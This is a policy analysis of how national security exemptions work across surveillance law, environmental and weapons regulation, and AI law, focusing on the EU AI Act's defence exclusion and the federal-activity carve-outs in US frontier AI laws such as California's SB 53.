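American agencies also collect data by ordering companies to provide it. Section 702, added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, allows this without a separate court order for each target, as long as the targets are foreigners abroad. A special court reviews the general procedures and can approve them for up to a year at a time. The agencies also pick up Americans' messages to and from those targets, and the main political dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search for those messages.

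Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could not realistically get one for each of the hundreds of thousands of foreigners under surveillance each year.

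In June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could replace a law passed by Congress with rules written by the president. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that by November supporters hoped to renew Section 702 by attaching it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived. Jim Himes, a leading Democratic supporter, expected "a very different 702" if Congress waited until the new year. The expiry date has given critics bargaining power, but it has not yet stopped any collection.

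Internal rules seem to have had more immediate effects. Officials have published surveillance statistics every year since 2014, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*. According to earlier editions, the FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans up to 3.4 million times in 2021 and about 5,500 times in 2024. Between those years, the FBI tightened its rules and stopped its systems from including this data in searches by default. It also changed how it counted searches, and more than half of the 2021 total related to one set of cyberattacks, so the underlying fall was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

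### The case for the exemption, and the remaining checks

Ordinary data protection rights could defeat the purpose of surveillance. A suspected spy could ask an agency what it holds on him, and even a refusal might tip him off. As with classified environmental studies, that risk justifies restricting access, but it does not justify exempting agencies from duties to secure data, delete old records and accept outside inspection.

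Agencies also argue that the surveillance works. Michigan Public reported that, according to the US government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. This figure measures how much officials use the information, not how many attacks it has prevented. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible.

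Independent reviewers with access to secret material have reached different conclusions about different programmes. In 2014 a US oversight board reviewed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and identified no threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme in 2015. In 2016 the British barrister David Anderson found a proven operational case for bulk interception and bulk personal datasets.

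Agencies can argue that banning them from buying data would disadvantage only their own side, since foreign governments and private companies could still buy it. But the law usually limits the state more strictly than private companies because the state, unlike an advertiser, can arrest someone or put them on a watch list.

In Europe, the main outside check on a state's own surveillance is the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no national security exclusion. A government may interfere with privacy for security reasons, but only under a clear law and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. In its 2021 *Big Brother Watch* judgment, the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but found that Britain's former system violated the Convention, partly because ministers, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. The Convention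 thus covers the cable tapping that EU data protection law leaves out. But the judgment came almost eight years after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked details of the surveillance in 2013. Without the leak, the applicants would probably not have known enough to sue.

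## Did these exemptions move dangerous activity, or shelter what was already there?

The exemptions mostly sheltered dangerous activity that was already there. Much of it was on military or government land when Congress passed the main environmental laws. The only clear case of relocation is the 2025 reactor programme, where the government invited the companies in. American biodefence grew after 2001 because of new public money, and its growth had little to do with escaping a law.

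| History | Form of exemption | What gathered in the exempt sector | Was it there before? | What later reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental law | Waivers, immunity from fines, a narrow definition of waste | Contaminated land on bases | Mostly yes | Cleanup agreements, and fines for hazardous waste violations from 1992 |
| US nuclear weapons plants | Self-regulation | Radioactive and chemical waste | Yes, from the start | Court rulings, a criminal investigation, the end of plutonium production |
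| Biological Weapons Convention | Allowance for defensive work, without inspections | A hidden Soviet weapons programme, and later many more US biodefence laboratories | Partly. The Soviet army already had laboratories, but Biopreparat and much of the US growth were new | Defectors and the Soviet collapse. Outside rules limit ordinary accidents in US laboratories |
| Data protection law | Scope exclusion in the EU, gaps in US law | Bulk interception and purchased personal data | Interception yes, purchases mostly no | European court rulings, tighter internal rules at the FBI |

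### Which effects appear where

Sheltering is clearest at nuclear weapons plants such as Hanford, which kept discharging untreated liquid long after Congress passed the main environmental laws. The effect looks weaker on military bases. Presidents seldom used their waivers there, so immunity from fines probably sheltered more pollution than the waivers did. In Europe, data protection law still doesn't cover a security service's own cable taps, although human rights law does.

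After the reactors, the most plausible case of relocation is American agencies buying personal data. These agencies were already conducting surveillance, but they shifted from a regulated method to a largely unregulated one. The legal gap may explain only part of that shift. There is no good evidence that anyone moved civilian work onto military bases or into biodefence to escape a rule. The Soviet Union did the opposite and hid military work in civilian institutes.

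The cases where governments stretched national security exemptions to cover civilian activity are mostly recent and American. Since 2025, the United States has exempted coal plants, sterilisers and Gulf oil drilling on national security grounds, though the clause used for the coal plants was never limited to military sites. In a smaller European case, French criminal investigators used phone records that companies were storing for national security.

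Biodefence doesn't fit any of these effects well, because the treaty's allowance made its growth legal but didn't cause it. The defence budget may be a better predictor of where dangerous activity will concentrate than the wording of the exemption.

### How the defence share can rise when nothing moves

In a hypothetical example, defence accounts for 20 of 100 units of total risk and everyone else accounts for the other 80. A new safety law halves the risk of whatever it covers.

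| Invented scenario | Civilian risk | Defence risk | Total | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Law covers everyone | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Law exempts defence, nothing moves | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Law exempts defence, and activity carrying 10 units moves there | 35 | 30 | 65 | 46% |

If the law exempts defence and no activity moves, the defence share of risk rises from a fifth to a third, even though defence is exactly as dangerous as before and total risk has fallen by 40%. This is residual concentration. Total risk is still 10 units higher than under a law that covers everyone, and that difference comes from sheltering. Relocation adds only another five units in this example, although it raises the defence share a lot.

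If activity is no more dangerous after it moves, relocation cancels the law's whole benefit only when all civilian activity moves. If moving makes activity more dangerous, much less has to move. Suppose the risk doubles because secrecy keeps critics away. Total risk would then return to 100 if a third of equally risky civilian projects moved, or if a single project carrying a third of the civilian risk did.

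Nobody seems to have measured the defence share of total risk in any of the four histories, but consumption figures are available for a civilian exemption. Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills pests in soil and cargo and also damages the ozone layer. In 1992 governments brought it under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, but exempted quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which stop pests from travelling with traded goods. These exempt uses were then about 10% of world consumption, according to the *Quarantine and Preshipment Taskforce Final Report* (2009) from TEAP, the treaty's technical advisers.

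TEAP (2026) reports that countries have since phased out about 62,000 tonnes of the other uses. As a result, exempt consumption now makes up nearly all reported use, even though it fell from an average of nearly 11,000 tonnes a year between 1995 and 2007 to about 8,000 tonnes in 2024.

The same exemption also led one country to stretch the definition of exempt use and another to move some treatment abroad. The United States is the only country that counts treating nursery soil before planting as a quarantine use, and it reported up to 1,476 tonnes for this purpose in 2009. Other countries had to phase this use out. New Zealand cut its exempt use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, mostly through alternatives and more efficient treatment, but partly by arranging for some cargo to be treated on arrival in India.

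The wider phase-out included the armed forces. The UN's environment programme counted the military among the sectors making progress in giving up ozone-depleting substances (UNEP, 2023).

### Other explanations for the pattern

Armed forces do dangerous work whatever the law says. An army that trains with live shells will leave explosives in the ground, and separating plutonium left contamination that was expensive to clean up at the private West Valley plant too. Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities doing the same job and found only a small gap in air pollution violations. That suggests pollution on bases comes more from the kind of work done there than from who supervises it. But few of those facilities were federal, and an average violation rate is weak evidence about rare disasters.

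Secrecy distorts the comparison in both directions. It can make defence programmes look safer than they are. But companies also hide failures, so an old military failure can look unusually bad just because the government later opened its files, as it did for Hanford in 1986.

Methyl bromide illustrates how large a hidden problem outside the exempt sector could be. TEAP cites research that puts unexplained emissions in China at roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, and it estimates emissions from exempt uses worldwide at 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes. If the unexplained gas comes from illegal civilian use, the exempt share of the real total is far lower than the official figures imply. Scientists could spot the discrepancy because they can measure the gas in the air, whoever released it. Most of the dangers in the four histories are much harder to detect from outside.

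A lack of verification is also different from an exemption. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether removing the exemption would have changed anything. Removing it did change things at the weapons plants, because the raid on Rocky Flats and the criminal case depended on environmental law applying there. Removing the Biological Weapons Convention's allowance for defensive work would have made the Soviet cover story harder to tell, but the weapons programme was already illegal and nobody could inspect it. At Groom Lake the waste rules applied throughout. Without the presidential waiver the public might have seen an inspection report, but the state secrets privilege would probably still have defeated the workers' case against the Air Force. In the Soviet and Groom Lake cases, the larger failure was that no independent outsider could check compliance.

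### Do companies move to escape regulation?

Some companies move activity to where a rule doesn't apply, but usually only part of it. Economists have mostly studied this with pollution and energy rules. They often compare how regulated companies change after a rule with how similar unregulated companies change over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

One of the largest shifts researchers have measured was in China, where the government told about 1,000 of the biggest industrial energy users to cut consumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Conglomerates*, found that these firms used about 16% less energy because they produced about 20% less, with no gain in efficiency. Unregulated companies with the same owners raised their output by about 12%, which made up for 40% of the regulated firms' lost production. Even after allowing for such shifts, the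 programme reduced total energy use by an estimated 4%.

Companies under financial pressure seem more likely to move production. In *Real effects of climate policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022) studied California's carbon market, which began in 2013. Their summary for the Cato Institute covers 2,806 industrial plants across the United States. Financially constrained firms cut emissions at their California plants by 33% relative to plants in other states, but their plants elsewhere emitted 29% more than those of companies with no presence in California. The constrained firms already owned similar plants with spare capacity. Firms with easier access to money did not shift emissions.

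Other studies found smaller effects or none. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used company data from 1966 to 1999 and found that the Clean Air Act's amendments led regulated multinationals to increase their foreign output by 9% and their foreign assets by 5.3%. An earlier version, *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, put the total at only about 0.6% of multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, found no evidence among 1,122 companies that the EU's carbon market had pushed emissions abroad. They concluded that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause such shifts.

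It can be hard to tell whether an activity moved or stopped. Greenstone found in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* that US counties under stricter air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to other counties. A job that moved from a strict county to a lenient one counts twice in that figure, as a loss in one and a gain in the other, so the figure doesn't measure how many jobs disappeared.

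Activity can also shift without any company moving, because customers turn to suppliers outside the rule. In China, unrelated competitors grew as well. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies in which stricter US environmental policy raised net imports. *Within-country leakage due to the exemption of small emitters from emissions pricing* presents a theoretical model with the same mechanism, in which a higher carbon price lets more of the exempt small emitters survive, including dirtier ones.

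*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) is the broadest recent review. The 25 modelling studies it covers predicted, on average, that emissions elsewhere would rise by 27% of the amount a carbon market saved, but estimates ranged from about −8% to 90%. Studies of actual outcomes found no statistically significant effect on international trade or on transfers of emissions within companies, but they did find a significant shift in investment. This makes sense if an existing factory is expensive to move but a company can choose where to build the next one.

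Mortgage lending may be the closest parallel to a shift between sectors in one country. Shadow banks lend without taking deposits and so avoid much of the regulation that applies to banks. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) uses a model to attribute about 60% of their growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. But *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that shadow banks replaced ordinary banks only for loans that were easy to sell on, and could not take over loans that a lender had to keep and finance itself.

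### How far this applies to defence

None of these studies measured transfers between civilian and state sectors. A company can choose to open a factory in the next state, but it cannot become a defence contractor unless a government wants its work. These results therefore probably overstate how many companies would move into an exempt defence sector without being invited. They are much less informative about how many would accept an invitation like the one to reactor companies.

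The Chinese result raises the most concern about companies that already do both civilian and defence work. The sister companies that grew were all in the same narrow industry as the regulated firm, so production moved to where the owner could already make the same thing. A contractor with similar civilian and defence divisions is in much the same position, provided its government customer agrees. Competition for customers matters less in older weapons work such as Hanford's, where the plutonium was not sold to the public.

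A government can also order its own research moved from a civilian agency to a military one, for reasons that have nothing to do with the cost of compliance. Studies of companies trying to save money are therefore a poor guide to such decisions.

The studies also measured output, jobs, investment and emissions. A 5% shift in these is usually a small problem, but a shift of that size could be a very large problem for catastrophic risk if it included the most dangerous project.

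### What evidence would tell the effects apart

If companies were moving production to avoid the rule, related firms in other industries should not have grown, and the Chinese study found that they hadn't. The equivalent test for defence would be whether programmes expand the work covered by a civilian rule more than their other work after that rule tightens. If all their work grows together, a bigger budget is the likelier explanation. Contracts and staff records could then show whether particular projects had moved from civilian to defence programmes.

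If an exemption is sheltering dangerous activity, the defence accident rate should fail to improve as the civilian rate does. Identifying residual concentration requires figures for total risk as well as shares of it. Stretching is often the easiest to investigate, because an auditor can ask what the armed forces receive from an exempt plant and whether they could get it elsewhere.

Changes in the law can also help show whether an exemption sheltered existing activity. After 1992, federal sites faced punitive fines for breaking hazardous waste law but still not for water pollution. If immunity from fines had been sheltering pollution, hazardous waste violations at those sites should have fallen faster than water violations. However, the Act that allowed these fines also gave the EPA new power to issue hazardous waste orders, so the comparison would test the combined effect of the fines and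 the orders.

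## What exactly does the EU AI Act exclude, and what stays inside it?

The AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a product with both civilian and military customers, and it covers a military system once the police start using it. It is unclear whether the Act covers a frontier model that a company trains only for a defence customer, because the exclusion refers to AI systems and the Act regulates models separately.

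### The wording of Article 2(3)

The exclusion has three subparagraphs, which DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces. Under the first, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security, no matter whom a state entrusts with the work. This subparagraph adds little to the EU treaty, so its scope depends on how the Court of Justice interprets the treaty.

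The second subparagraph contains the main exclusion. It removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" anyone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes.

The third exclusion covers AI that runs abroad. The Act normally applies to foreign suppliers and users if someone in the EU uses the AI's output, but not when the output serves only military, defence or national security purposes. An American company could therefore use AI in Virginia to analyse satellite images for a European army without having to follow the Act.

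The word "exclusively" stops a supplier from claiming the exclusion for a product it also sells to civilians or the police. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers one facial recognition system for both law enforcement and national security. The company must make the system comply with the Act.

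An army's military use of ordinary commercial software is outside the Act, even though the supplier's sale of the same software to the general market is inside it. The words "where and in so far" mean that the exclusion applies to each sale and each use separately, so the software's civilian users do not bring the army's use under the Act, as "exclusively" might suggest if read alone. *Recital 24* confirms this reading, and "with or without modification" means that the army can adapt the software without losing the exclusion.

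Because the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", it depends on the purpose for which the AI is used. A private contractor gathering intelligence for a security agency is outside the Act, but a defence ministry doing civilian work is not excluded just because it is a defence ministry. A ministry that used AI to screen applicants for ordinary office jobs, for example, would have a fairly weak claim to the exclusion.

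The phrase probably also covers companies that develop military systems without a government contract. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, complained in its *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* that an early draft left this unclear. The Commission may take a narrower view, since its guidelines mention only private operators that a member state has entrusted with a task.

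The Act does not define military, defence or national security purposes. For national security, the European Commission uses the definition from the EU Court of Justice's 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment and adds that road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify. The Act still covers ordinary police work, as well as the EU's police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex. The Commission also quotes the Court's warning that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable, so it apparently won't treat a government's claim of national security as final. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court can settle what the exclusion means.

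"Military" has no comparable definition. ECNL asked whether a facial recognition system would count as military if soldiers used it on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission, or if civilian staff used it on the same mission. The final Act also excludes "defence" purposes, which probably covers the soldiers' use, but the civilian staff's use is harder to classify.

### How the wording changed

The European Commission proposed a much narrower exclusion in 2021. Its draft excluded only military AI, and a recital limited the exclusion further to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. National governments then widened the exclusion during negotiations in the Council of the EU.

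| Stage | AI systems excluded | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Those developed or used exclusively for military purposes | |
| Draft by the Slovenian presidency of the Council, November 2021 | Those developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes | Added national security |
| Council position, December 2022 | Any system, insofar as someone sells or uses it for military, defence or national security activities | Dropped "exclusively", and added defence, private entities and output from abroad |
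| European Parliament position, June 2023 | Those developed or used exclusively for military purposes | Kept the Commission's wording, so national security stayed inside |
| Final Act, 2024 | Any system, where and in so far as someone sells or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Restored "exclusively" and kept most of what the Council had added |

The governments got most of what they wanted, but restoring the word "exclusively" still matters. Without it, a supplier could have argued that the Act did not cover its sales to an army, even when it sold the same product to other customers.

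The opening sentence of Recital 24 still describes the exclusion without the word "exclusively", much as the Council's draft did. This probably makes little difference, since a recital cannot override an article and later sentences of Recital 24 put mixed-purpose systems inside the Act. But a government that wanted to read the exclusion broadly could quote the opening sentence.

### Three cases that the text mostly settles

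A targeting system that a company builds for an army and sells to nobody else is outside the Act. Neither the requirements for high-risk AI nor the bans on certain practices apply to it. If the company later offers the same system to border police, it has to make the system comply with the Act. If the system runs on a general-purpose model that is already on the civilian market, the model's developer still has to meet its own obligations under the Act for that model.

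When a defence ministry buys a commercial chatbot, the seller keeps the same duties, such as making sure that users know they are dealing with an AI. The ministry has no duties under the Act when it uses the chatbot to plan an operation, but it might have some if it used it for a civilian task.

The Act applies to a military system when police use it for law enforcement, even temporarily. *Recital 24* makes the new user, in this case the police force, responsible for ensuring that the system complies. The European Commission adds that the user must check this beforehand. That could be difficult, because the manufacturer never had to prepare the Act's technical documentation and may be unable to share what it does have. Even with full documentation, some military systems would be unlawful for most police work. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places,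 with exceptions such as searching for particular victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

For now, police who adopt a military system face few other requirements. The duties for high-risk uses such as policing were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The bans have applied since February 2025. A year later, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Regulators have therefore had little chance to show how they would distinguish police work from national security.

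The line between national security and law enforcement may be hard to draw in practice. ECNL cites Pegasus, spyware that its maker nominally sold for national security but that governments allegedly also used for law enforcement. ECNL argues that AI developers will not distinguish between a tool for investigating organised drug crime and one for investigating a bomb threat. The legal definitions also overlap. The Court counts preventing terrorism as national security, while the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, so a police counter-terrorism unit could plausibly claim to be doing either.

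### A frontier model for a defence customer

The hardest case, and the one that matters most for catastrophic risk, is a frontier model that a company trains for a European defence ministry and never offers to anyone else.

The Act distinguishes AI systems, which are the finished software people use, from general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers build into systems. Recital 97 states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The strictest model rules apply to the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers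 up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The defence exclusion mentions only AI systems. Two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for development before a product reaches the market, cover both AI systems and AI models. The Slovenian draft of the research exclusion, which ECNL reproduces, mentioned only systems, and legislators later added models. They did not make the same change to the defence exclusion. The omission may have been deliberate or an oversight, but a court would start from the words they adopted.

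A literal reading does not settle the case, though, because the duties on models apply only once someone places the model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's definition of placing a model on the market, which is supplying it for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". Duties on AI systems can also begin when someone puts a system into service, which includes building one for their own use, but the Act has no such rule for models.

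The result may therefore depend on who trains the model and how the ministry gets it:

- If the ministry trains the model itself and keeps it, nobody has supplied it commercially, so the duties probably do not apply.
- If a company trains the model and sells the ministry a copy, the duties probably do apply. The Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as a way of placing it on the market, and it sets no minimum number of customers.
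- If the ministry commissions the model and the company develops it on the ministry's behalf, the ministry may be the one the Act treats as the provider. It could then argue that it never placed the model on the market.
- If the company delivers a finished military system with its own model inside, the answer is less clear. Normally the model counts as being on the market once the developer sells the system or puts it into service. But the Act does not apply to an exclusively military system, so the company could argue that this rule never takes effect.

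These are inferences, since none of the European Commission's examples involves a defence customer. In one example, the Commission treats a model as being on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Taken literally, this might include a model that an intelligence agency trained to choose surveillance targets. That reading is doubtful, because the agency is not engaged in commercial activity and its government would invoke the protection for national security powers in the first subparagraph.

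There are also good arguments that defence-only models should be outside the Act altogether. The reasons in Recital 24 apply about as well to a model as to a system, and it would be odd to exclude a weapon but regulate its main component. The company could also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by a significant impact on the EU market and harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". A model that only one customer can access may not fit that description.

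Two points weaken the last argument. The definition also covers foreseeable harm to public health and safety, and the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for taking a model out of the systemic risk category. On balance, the text supports applying the duties to a company that sells a frontier model to an EU ministry, but the Commission is unlikely to try to enforce them against that government's wishes.

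The Act would not normally apply to a model that an American company trained for the Pentagon and never supplied in the EU, even without a defence exclusion.

### Military versions of civilian models

More commonly, a developer adapts a civilian model for military use, as Mistral AI has offered to do for the French armed forces. If only the armed forces receive the resulting system, it looks exclusively military. But the European Commission still counts a model as the same model after its developer modifies it following the main training run. For a model with systemic risk, the developer's continuing duty to assess and reduce those risks would seem to cover the military version too.

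If the ministry fine-tuned the model itself, it would rarely take on the duties of a model provider, because few modifications are large enough. The Commission's rule of thumb is that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

So a developer that sells to both markets keeps its duties for the model, but it may give regulators only limited information about military work. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model before release. The report explains how people have used the model and are expected to use it, and why the developer considers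 the risks acceptable.

The developer must submit this report "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws" that apply to it. Those laws need not be European, so an American company could remove whatever US secrecy law requires it to. Unlike California's SB 53, the code does not require the developer to describe what it has removed, so the AI Office might not learn how a model behaves in classified work, or even that anything was removed.

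Samwald and colleagues allow less secrecy elsewhere in the code. Developers must give the AI Office their general safety framework unredacted. They may redact reports of serious incidents only as far as other EU law requires, with no separate allowance for national security. If a model failed dangerously during classified work, its developer could face a conflict between the code and a national secrecy law. For testing, the code suggests substitutes for classified material, so a developer could check a model for dangerous weapons knowledge without handling secrets.

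### The dispute over the exclusion

Member states justify the exclusion mainly by citing the EU treaty and international law, as described in the first section, and add that security work has its own operational needs. There is also a practical concern that civilian market regulators might be able to demand technical records about intelligence tools if the Act covered them.

ECNL replied that the Act sets basic product standards, such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and was never meant to regulate security policy. Without those standards, it argued, unreliable systems could be used where mistakes are especially dangerous. This is probably ECNL's strongest argument, although an army can also write such standards into its contracts.

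ECNL proposed to keep an exclusion for military operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. For national security, it wanted governments to show that each exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate, and to remain bound by other EU law. Seven organisations endorsed the proposal, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups.

Near the end of negotiations, ECNL warned in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) that governments could "recycle" banned AI systems for national security. It also called for risk assessments of military and security systems before and during their use. The final Act requires neither these assessments nor a test of necessity. Legislators could have chosen a middle option and given the security services lighter duties, as the Act does for the police in several places.

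Vogiatzoglou says in Verfassungsblog that the Act conflicts with the Court's case law because it excludes private companies as well as governments. Vogiatzoglou argues that this case law is part of the EU's primary law and overrides the Act, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

A fairly strong answer is that the treaty limits what the EU may regulate but does not oblige legislators to regulate everything up to that limit. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court was interpreting a privacy law that already put duties on phone companies. The AI Act, by contrast, expressly excludes private companies when their purpose is military or security work. The Court could decide that the treaty did not require such a broad exclusion and still leave it in force.

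Even then, data protection law might fill part of the gap if Vogiatzoglou's broader reading is right. That would help with surveillance but do little about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Vogiatzoglou also expects the exclusion to be more of a "power play" than something governments often use. Besides the cost of making separate versions, security agencies may lack the money and skills to develop AI without industry, and useful AI tends to start as a commercial product. Systems developed with EU security research funding must also follow EU law.

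This prediction is reasonable for suppliers, most of whom can sell the same compliant product to everyone and so have little need for the exclusion. It is less convincing for users, because an army relies on the exclusion whenever it uses a civilian product for a military purpose, even if nobody has built a special version. The supplier will have tested the product for civilian conditions, and the Act does not require anyone to test it again for military ones.

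## What do other AI laws and treaties exempt?

US frontier AI laws have no general exclusion for defence models. Developers don't have to assess risks from the federal government's lawful activity, but they keep their duties for the model. The Council of Europe's AI treaty and several national laws exclude defence much more directly. Since June 2026, the US government has been setting up tests of civilian models before release, and the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, decides which models the tests cover.

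### "Lawful activity of the federal government"

California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill, define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. All three exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The original RAISE Act dates from 2025, and the exclusion is in an amended version that closely follows California's law.

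The phrase weakens only those duties that depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, but many do. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it must summarise its assessments when it releases a model. Neither duty requires the developer to consider the possibility that US forces will lawfully use the model in a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage abroad.

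The developer's other duties remain. It must publish a report when it "deploys" a new model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, and none of the three texts exempts deployment to a government agency. It must still assess the risk that a civilian customer uses the model to make a weapon. It must also assess the risk from unlawful federal conduct, although the texts don't specify who decides what is lawful, and a developer will rarely know enough about an agency's work to judge.

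The exclusion covers only the US federal government, so it does not apply to a developer's sales to the French army or a state police force. The EU's exclusion covers any army.

Some incident reports are also unaffected. SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, whether or not the event meets the definition of catastrophic risk. So if loss of control during a lawful military exercise killed a soldier, the developer would apparently have to tell California within 15 days. New York's deadline is 72 hours. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the rule on national security redactions covers documents developers publish, and incident reports have no matching rule because they go to the state in confidence. Federal secrecy law would probably override the duty to report classified details.

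The exclusion is less clear about catastrophic accidents. If an agency uses a model lawfully and the model evades the agency's control, the wording leaves room for the developer to argue that the risk came from lawful federal activity. The better reading is that the government did not carry out the escape, especially since the definition separately lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the user could be an agency.

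### Why California added the phrase

The exclusion was in SB 53 by 5 September 2025, about three weeks before the bill became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had passed an earlier version 10–0. The committee's analysis for an 11 September hearing lists the exclusion among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no more specific reason.

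The analysis lists only business groups as opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which makes industry the most likely source of the request. But the same list of changes includes dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the analysis does not show who asked for which change.

California's limited power over the federal government may also have contributed. That would explain the phrase in New York's law too, but not in the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can regulate federal agencies. The bill's drafters probably copied the states' definition along with its exceptions.

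### A model fine-tuned for a classified agency

The phrase is hardest to apply when a developer adapts a model for secret work. For example, a large developer might take a frontier model it already sells, fine-tune it on classified data for an intelligence agency, remove its refusals to discuss hacking and pathogens, and install it on the agency's computers.

The altered model is still a frontier model under SB 53. Giving it to the agency counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If the changes are substantial, the developer must publish a new report covering the model's intended uses and summarising the risk assessments.

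The developer can redact the report for national security reasons. If the contract is secret, the developer may not even be able to say what kind of material it removed, and very little of the report might remain.

What the assessment must cover depends on where the danger comes from:

- The developer can leave out the agency's lawful hacking of foreign networks.
- It must include the risk that someone steals the altered model from the company's own servers, because the definition covers development and storage as well as use.
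- An agency employee who used the model to plan a private crime would not be carrying out lawful federal activity, so that risk stays in.
- If a private contractor runs the model for the agency, the text does not settle whether the contractor's work is activity "of the federal government".

If a federal agency does the fine-tuning itself, however, it has no duties under New York's law. The law puts duties on a "person" who trains a frontier model, and it defines a person as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body. SB 53 also uses the word "person" but leaves it out of its list of definitions.

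The FRONTIER Act would let the developer delay publishing its report for a deployment that is confidential for security reasons. The developer would have to publish only once it deployed the model without those restrictions, which might never happen if the agency is the only customer. It would still have to send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the day it delivered the model. The bill would also require developers to give this official an unredacted copy of anything they redact.

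That improves on SB 53, which lets the company keep the redacted material in its own files, because an official outside the customer agency would know that the model existed and how the developer had assessed it. But the official would belong to the same administration as the agency, and the assessment could still leave out the agency's lawful uses.

### The FRONTIER Act's other security provisions

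The bill would require much more outside checking than SB 53. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit. The auditor could see unredacted material, but the developer could insist on security measures, such as having the auditor read it on the premises or take no notes.

The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether they were keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Verifiers would be entitled to see whatever they reasonably needed. The bill makes no express exception for classified work, but in practice a verifier without a security clearance could not see that work. The verifier's report would have to describe any important limit on access, so the government would at least know that the verifier had not seen everything.

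The bill defines "acceptable" by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it places no special limit on which benefits count. On a literal reading, a developer could count the model's value to the armed forces while ignoring the danger from the same lawful use. The drafters may not have intended this, but a developer with large defence contracts would have an incentive to read the definition that way.

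The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The same definition of catastrophic risk applies here, so the Secretary could not base an order on the danger from a lawful Pentagon operation. An order based on something else, such as a model escaping its developer's control, could still affect the Pentagon. It would also apply to any fine-tuned version of the model, including military versions, unless the order excluded them.

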